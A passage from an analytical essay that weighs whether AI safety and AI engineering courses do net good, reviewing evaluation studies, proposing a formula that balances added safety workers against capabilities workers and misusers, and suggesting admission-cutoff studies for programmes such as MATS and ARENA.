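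*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a narrower lesson. An agent skill is an add-on that gives an AI agent instructions and sometimes code. Students already knew how to review code, and if they found nothing wrong with it, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe. The class taught them to ask what installing the skill would allow the agent to do. This habit is useful to any engineer who builds agents, and they can learn it without being particularly concerned about AI.

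Younger and less specialised students have taken similar units. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluates workshops in schools, and *The World of AI* (2025) describes a course for first-year engineering students. Scores on responsibility and safeguards in that course rose sharply, but the earlier scores came from two multiple-choice questions and the later ones from marks for a final presentation, so the change of test could explain some or all of the rise.

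| Teaching | Knowledge or skill | Attitudes | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-week safety course in Japan | 16 of 19 respondents said they had at least somewhat learned to reason about ethics and safety | 16 of 19 were satisfied with the course | Not measured |
| Class on agent skills | Among 11 respondents, confidence in checking a skill rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5 | Students began asking what they would authorise | Not measured |
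| Workshops in Australian schools | Students rated their knowledge of AI higher afterwards | Views of AI barely moved, apart from a small change in worry about jobs | Not measured |
| Course for first-year engineers | Scores rose from 5.9 to 8.5, on different tests | Students reported more positive views of AI | Not measured |

The first two columns are encouraging, though teachers usually surveyed their own courses and the students who replied may have been the keenest. The last column is the one that matters for this question, because a student can learn to recognise a dangerous system and then go to work on it. Knowing how a safeguard fails also helps anyone who wants to get past it. According to Abdalla and colleagues, few studies have observed students applying what they learned, even for ethics teaching in general. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which argues for putting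 ethics into theoretical computing classes, says that nobody has tested whether students in such classes apply the lessons in later technical courses.

Attitudes can also change in unexpected ways. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism felt more able to deal with ethical problems at work. They were also somewhat more likely to agree, for example, that computing can solve any problem given enough resources. People with both views might well join a frontier lab sincerely believing they could fix its problems from inside.

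The survey can't show that the courses caused either difference, because people who take an ethics course may already differ from those who don't. Padiyath and colleagues also found that people who felt more able to act were more likely to say they had acted on an ethical problem at work. That confidence may lead people to act, but it may also come from having acted.

Any effect on attitudes may fade unless the teaching is repeated. In studies by Horton and colleagues, summarised by Abdalla and colleagues, an ethics module raised students' interest in ethics and their confidence in handling ethical problems. Their scores fell between semesters, and a module in the next semester brought them back up. Several modules in one semester raised confidence no more than a single module did. A long open course might therefore do better to return to safety at intervals than to cover it all in the first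 lesson.

Among working researchers, concern about misuse doesn't reliably lead to precautions either. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 48 people who worked on language technology. While 77% considered the possible misuse of their work somewhat or very important, only 46% thought about it often or always, and about 32% took no steps to prevent it. The survey predates ChatGPT, and 208 others opened it without finishing, so present-day figures could be quite different. Of the respondents, 63% didn't feel positive about their institutions' support, which suggests that some lacked practical help more than concern.

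### Telling selection from teaching

MATS and ARENA graduates probably follow different careers from ordinary engineering students mostly because the programmes attract and select people already interested in safety. ARENA's participants rated their confidence in a safety career at 7.4 out of 10 before the first lesson, and nearly a third were already in the field. Teaching explains much of the gain in skill, and probably leads some people into safety work who wouldn't otherwise have chosen it. One MATS alumnus said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, but was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing.

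MATS could measure its own effect fairly cheaply. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. Mentors ranked the applicants who reached the last stage, made about 120 offers and put others on a waiting list. The last person to get an offer from a mentor and the first to miss out are presumably very similar. MATS could look up both groups two years later and compare their jobs, without needing a survey. Some people who missed out will have joined ARENA or another programme, but they belong in the comparison because that is what would have happened without MATS.

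The meat experiments show that a lesson can change a minor, frequent choice for some people, and the job survey suggests that a choice that requires more sacrifice is harder to change. There is no comparable evidence for open courses, since nobody appears to have randomly given some students in an AI engineering course a safety lesson and then followed their careers.

Such a trial would need thousands of students. If 2% of students would go into safety work anyway and a safety lesson raised this to 3%, researchers would need to trace the jobs of about 3,800 students with the lesson and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ARENA would need nearly 300 classes of 26 to teach that many. DeepLearning.AI enrols far more than that in a week, although many never finish, and it would have to ask for permission to follow them. Researchers could use the same records to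 check whether the lesson also sent more people into capabilities work, which could easily happen if students who become interested in AI safety apply to frontier labs and then move to other teams.

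## How to estimate the effect of one course

Nobody has run such a trial, but a teacher deciding whether to publish a course can make a rough estimate. The teacher multiplies the number of students by how much the course changes each student's chance of doing safety work, doing capabilities work or misusing AI, and then by the value or harm of each. Nearly all the difficulty is in guessing what the students would have done without the course.

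### The formula

Comparing a course's benefits with its harms requires a common unit. Here the unit is one safety worker's output over five years, so a course that scores +3 does as much good as adding three safety workers for five years.

*E* = *N* × (*a* · Δ*S* − *b* · Δ*C* / *R* − *H* · Δ*M*)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *E* | Effect of the course, in added safety workers |
| *N* | Number of students |
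| Δ*S* | Change the course makes in a student's chance of doing safety work |
| Δ*C* | The same for capabilities work |
| Δ*M* | The same for misuse |
| *a* | Share of the extra safety workers who enlarge the field, instead of taking a job that someone equally good would have filled |
| *b* | The same share for capabilities workers |
| *R* | Break-even ratio: the number of added capabilities workers whose harm cancels the benefit of one added safety worker |
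| *H* | Harm done by one added misuser, in safety workers |

Each Δ is the chance of an outcome with the course minus the chance without it. Suppose 1,000 people take a course and 30 of them later do safety work, but 28 of the 30 would have done so anyway. The course led two more people to do safety work, so Δ*S* is 0.2%, not 3%. The same subtraction applies to harm, and if a course draws people away from capabilities work, Δ*C* is negative.

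Someone who starts safety work six months sooner because of a course, but would have started anyway, counts as a tenth of a worker over five years. A model that the non-profit Center for AI Safety commissioned for its own programmes also subtracts the research that would have happened without them. It treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, so one year of research now is worth about as much as six years of research done eight years from now. People who expect safety research to become more useful once more advanced models exist would give later research more weight instead. The model counts only useful research and subtracts nothing for capabilities work or misuse.

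The formula above also leaves out ordinary benefits, such as better hospital software and higher wages, and the civic arguments for wide teaching. A course with a slightly negative score could easily be worth publishing for those reasons.

### What students would have done otherwise

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety, including MATS and ARENA. None had published a comparison group of any kind. Thomas-Walters argues that a graduate's job makes the field bigger only if the graduate wouldn't have got it without the programme and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good. A teacher can estimate these two conditions separately, starting with whether the student would have learned the material without the course.

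ARENA asked participants in its eighth course how long the material would have taken them to learn alone. Their answers averaged about 9.6 weeks. The course taught that material in four weeks and used a fifth for projects, so it saved each participant about 5.6 weeks of learning time. For all 26 participants, that is 146 weeks, or a little over half of one safety worker in the unit used here.

But one participant said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. If that person would never have learned the material without the course, and needed it to work in safety, the course added a worker whose total working time exceeds the time it saved all the other students combined. The estimate therefore depends much more on how many students would have given up or never started than on how fast the rest would have learned.

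AI tutors probably make self-study faster. ARENA's participants estimated that learning the interpretability week's material on their own would have taken 3.5 weeks in the sixth course, 3.2 in the seventh and 2.4 in the eighth. This decline is consistent with AI tools getting better at explaining things, but the eighth course also had more people with research training, who may learn faster. AI tutors can answer questions at any hour, but it is less clear that they get anyone to study for five weeks.

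Students also might not have taken another course even if one was available. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019) studied a $7,000 online master's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech. For the first intake, in 2014, the admissions officer read applications in order of undergraduate grades and stopped making immediate offers after about 500. The cut-off fell at a grade average of 3.26, which applicants could not have known in advance. Applicants just above it were about 20 percentage points more likely to enrol in the program than those just below. They were no less likely to enrol elsewhere, so almost none of the extra students would have taken another degree instead.

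Goodman and colleagues also found no sign that the degree replaced free online courses or other informal training, although only 38% of applicants answered that survey. This is good evidence that a new programme can reach people whom existing ones don't. It applies less well to another free introduction to fine-tuning, which offers no respected degree and nothing that students can't get elsewhere. The applicants also made their choices years before anyone could study with a capable AI tutor.

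It is harder to judge whether the student would have reached the same job without the course. Thomas-Walters cites a survey in which 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and thinks people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own. That seems right, though they might have taken much longer. In a reply to the audit, Kidd stressed speed and pointed out that 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

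None of the audited programmes has published anything on whether its graduates' employers would otherwise have found someone as good. The audit cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from safety research programmes in 2026, while the field is mainly short of senior mentors, experienced managers and people who award grants. If so, many junior graduates are competing for the same posts, and *a* is low. Frontier labs have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, so they may be more willing to hire a good engineer in addition to the others, which would make *b* higher than *a*. An easy way to find out is to ask hiring managers, when they make an offer, what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied.

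### Break-even ratios

The 2023 MATS post *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* proposed that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety is worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers were doing things that hardly mattered, such as image generation, and that safety research had more easy problems left to solve. In the 2026 discussion of Bergal's essay, the commenter with the later data on MATS alumni put the ratio closer to 100 but said 10 was not a crazy figure.

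Neither figure comes from a calculation, and both come from people with a stake in MATS, which looks better when the ratio is higher. The figures also describe typical researchers, such as the image-generation researcher MATS had in mind. Someone who joins the team that does a frontier lab's initial training runs is probably different. If that person speeds up AI ten times as much as a typical capabilities researcher, a ratio of 100 falls to 10, and a ratio of 10 falls to 1.

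Another participant in the same discussion defended such programmes with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1 (10,500 to 1,500). The participant called this much better, and thought it very pessimistic to assume that half the graduates would go into capabilities work.

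With a break-even ratio of 5, the programme in this example has a positive net effect, because 500 − 500/5 = +400. But the improved ratio isn't what makes it beneficial. If the programme instead added 4,000 capabilities researchers and 500 safety researchers, the ratio would still improve, to 9.3:1, but the net effect would be 500 − 4,000/5 = −300.

The field started with ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, so a programme improves the ratio if it adds fewer than ten per safety researcher. But it does net good only if it adds fewer than *R* per safety researcher, and there's no reason *R* should equal the field's current ratio. If *R* is 100, a programme could make the ratio worse and still do good.

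The ratio of safety to capabilities work can improve while society becomes less ready for powerful AI, partly because adding people doesn't speed up every part of making AI safe. Passing laws takes time, and so does watching how a safeguard performs in use. Suppose this slow work takes eight years and is followed by 300 researcher-years of safety research, while powerful AI arrives after 84,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With the original numbers of researchers, the safety work takes 8.3 years and powerful AI arrives after 8.4, so society is ready about five weeks early. With 500 more people on each side, the safety work takes 8.2 years and powerful AI arrives after 8.0, so society is ready about ten weeks late, although the ratio has improved. The example exaggerates how much extra researchers speed up a lab, since it leaves out the need for computing power, but it shows that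 the total amount of capabilities work can matter as well as its ratio to safety work.

The example of 500 on each side also counts everyone the programme trained, including people whose career choices it didn't change. If all 500 safety researchers would have done safety work without the programme, and none of the 500 capabilities researchers would have gone into capabilities without it, the programme did only harm.

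### Three courses worked through

The table applies the formula to a short literacy course, an open engineering course and a selective programme. Every input is an assumption. The "low" columns combine the inputs that give the worst plausible result, and the "high" columns those that give the best. In all six cases, half of the people who take safety or capabilities jobs displace someone equally good (*a* = *b* = 0.5).

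| | Literacy, low | Literacy, high | Open, low | Open, high | Selective, low | Selective, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (*N*) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra people in safety work (*N* · Δ*S*) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Extra people in capabilities work (*N* · Δ*C*) | 2 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Extra misusers (*N* · Δ*M*) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
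| Break-even ratio (*R*) | 5 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Harm per misuser (*H*) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| **Result (*E*)** | **−1.2** | **+1.0** | **−35** | **+24** | **−0.5** | **+4.0** |

A figure of 0.1 misusers means a one-in-ten chance that the course adds one. The high figure for the selective programme is based on a similar measurement in biomedicine. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career in Federally Funded Biomedical Research* estimated that US fellowships raised the chance of winning a later research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The low figure assumes that everyone who did safety work after the programme would have done it anyway. The figures for the open course are guesses, because nobody has tracked what its students went on to do.

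Each of the three courses could have a positive or negative score, but for different reasons. For the open course, inputs between the extremes would be 30 extra people in safety work, 200 in capabilities work, a 50% chance of one extra misuser, and a harm of 5 per misuser. The score is then 12.5 − 100/*R*, where *R* is the break-even ratio. It is −7.5 when *R* is 5, zero when *R* is 8, +2.5 when *R* is 10, and +11.5 when *R* is 100. So two people who agreed on everything about the students could disagree about whether to publish the course, even if both accepted the 2023 range of 5 to 10.

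Hiring matters nearly as much. If only a quarter of the extra safety workers but three-quarters of the extra capabilities workers enlarge their fields, the result at a ratio of 10 falls from +2.5 to −10.

For the selective programme, the break-even ratio hardly matters. With four extra people in safety work and three in capabilities work, the result is 2 − 1.5/*R*, which is positive at any ratio above 0.75. The sign depends instead on Δ*S*. To do net good at a ratio of 5, a programme that adds three capabilities workers has to add more than 0.6 safety workers. A programme that picks only people already committed to safety might not add even that many.

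The literacy course could also be helpful or harmful overall, but the total is about one worker for every 100,000 learners. It makes more sense to judge such a course by whether people learn to use AI sensibly.

### Rare outcomes

Averages like these can be badly wrong if a few students account for most of the effect. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Suppose one student in 300 starts an organisation that brings 30 people into safety work who would otherwise have done something else. That adds ten safety workers per 100 students, five times the benefit in the middle case for the selective programme. The effect of such a programme may depend mostly on whether it produces founders.

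The same reasoning applies to rare harms. At a break-even ratio of 100, the middle case for the open course turns negative once the average misuser does more harm than 28 safety workers do good. An ordinary fraudster probably does less damage than that, but someone who supplied a deepfake tool to thousands of people, or helped to kill someone, could do more.

Past results are a poor guide to rare, extreme events. If one student in 10,000 does something disastrous, a programme with 1,000 graduates has about a 90% chance of having had no such case, so its clean record is only slightly reassuring. If a programme has already produced one famous founder, the average across its alumni may overstate the chance of another.

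It is more honest to report a course's ordinary effects separately from the rare catastrophic ones, because the probability of a catastrophe is too uncertain to put into the formula. A one-in-10,000 chance that a course adds someone who does as much harm as a million safety workers do good is worth −100, more than every other term in the table. At one in 100,000 it is worth −10, and nobody can tell these two probabilities apart. GAO's auditors couldn't put a number on the danger from nuclear training in 1979 either. The estimate should also cover which parts of the course make a disaster more likely, because a teacher can drop a finished tool for attacking websites without knowing the exact probability that someone would have used it.

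### Many small contributions

One additional average researcher at the frontier brings a given model forward by roughly 6 to 18 minutes, based on the estimates from the research production function. The effect of one course that adds one such researcher may be negligible, but 1,000 such courses would together bring the model forward by roughly four to twelve days.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of every one of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference alone. Small benefits add up in the same way, so his argument is a reason to count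 small effects but doesn't show that they are harmful.

The effects of individual courses are hard to add up when one course can replace another. Suppose ten similar courses teach 100 people each, and none of these 1,000 people would have learned the material if all ten had closed. If only one closed, 80 of its students would move to another. Each teacher would be right to estimate that their own course adds only 20 people. The ten estimates sum to 200, which leaves out the other 800 people.

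Estimates can also give a course too much credit. Hobbhahn also credited personal grants, early supporters and the donors who provided Apollo's starting money. If Apollo needed all of these, each can correctly claim that it wouldn't exist without them, but adding up their claims would count Apollo several times. In a 2023 survey of 329 people by Bergal's team, 60% named a programme the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. Bergal warns that some respondents came through the programmes themselves, and that knowing who was asking may have influenced the answers. Even accurate answers wouldn't show how many of these people would have ended up elsewhere. Programmes also share alumni. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analysed more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that over 10% of fellows went on to do another one.

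The effect of an action is the difference it makes, given what other people will do, rather than an equal share of the credit. Parfit imagined 100 trapped miners who can be saved if four people stand on a platform. Three people are already there, and a fourth will join if you don't. You could instead save ten other people by yourself. Dividing the credit equally would give you 25 lives for joining the platform, more than the ten you could save alone. But the miners will be saved either way, and if you join the platform, the other ten will die.

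A teacher deciding about one course should therefore use the marginal figure, which is 20 people in the ten-course example. A government deciding whether to fund or restrict all ten should use the total of 1,000. A teacher who wants others to follow their example should use a figure between the two. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that models like its own leave out interactions between programmes, effects that appear only past a threshold, and effects too diffuse to trace.

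### Studies that would improve the estimate

For selective programmes, the most useful study would compare applicants just above and just below the admission line, as already suggested for MATS. Thomas-Walters proposes doing this across the whole field by checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The programmes already have application scores but would need consent or another legal basis to reuse them.

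In its usual form, the study fits an equation to the applicants near the line:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*A* + β₂*D* + β₃(*A* × *D*) + error

Here *Y* is 1 if the person ends up in safety work and 0 if not, *A* is 1 for people above the line, and *D* is the distance of their score from it. The terms with *D* account for better applicants being more likely to end up in safety work anyway. The coefficient β₁, the jump at the line, is the effect of getting in. The method works only if people just above and just below the line are otherwise alike. Thomas-Walters supports this assumption with a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. Their later ratings typically differed from their first by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two who did best had first been rated below average.

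The main difficulty is getting enough people. If 50% of near misses and 60% of the people just above the line do safety work, a simple comparison needs about 390 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a seven-point effect, like the one for biomedical fellowships, would require about 800 on each side. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time. If all 17 audited programmes supplied ten people from each side of the line twice a year, they would have 340 on each side after a year, so it would be quicker to include past rounds. Fitting the equation above requires even more people, because it also involves estimating the slopes.

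Biomedicine has used this design for years, with mixed success. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found that a US postdoctoral fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of roughly 20%. They suggest the effect may be small partly because rejected applicants find money elsewhere. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that scientists who narrowly missed a grant later outperformed those who narrowly won one. Rejection may have driven out less determined scientists, so a study of safety programmes should follow everyone who was near the cutoff, including people who leave the field. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* found that the method had significant limitations for fellowships and recommended testing its assumptions before using it.

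Even a good result would apply only to borderline applicants. It wouldn't measure a programme's effect on its best students, who may include the next founder of an organisation like Apollo but are also the most likely to succeed without help. The researchers should also record who goes into capabilities work.

The organisers of an open course, which has no admission cutoff, could randomly give extra help, such as reminders or a free mentor, to half of the people who sign up. Suppose this raises the share who finish from 10% to 15%, and the share who later do capabilities work from 4.0% to 4.2%. If the help affects careers only by getting people to finish, then finishing raises the chance of capabilities work by 0.2/5, or four percentage points, among people who finished only because of the help. Detecting the 0.2-point difference between the groups would take about 154,000 people in each.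 DeepLearning.AI had 1.2 million learners in 2025, so it could run the study with about a quarter of a year's learners.
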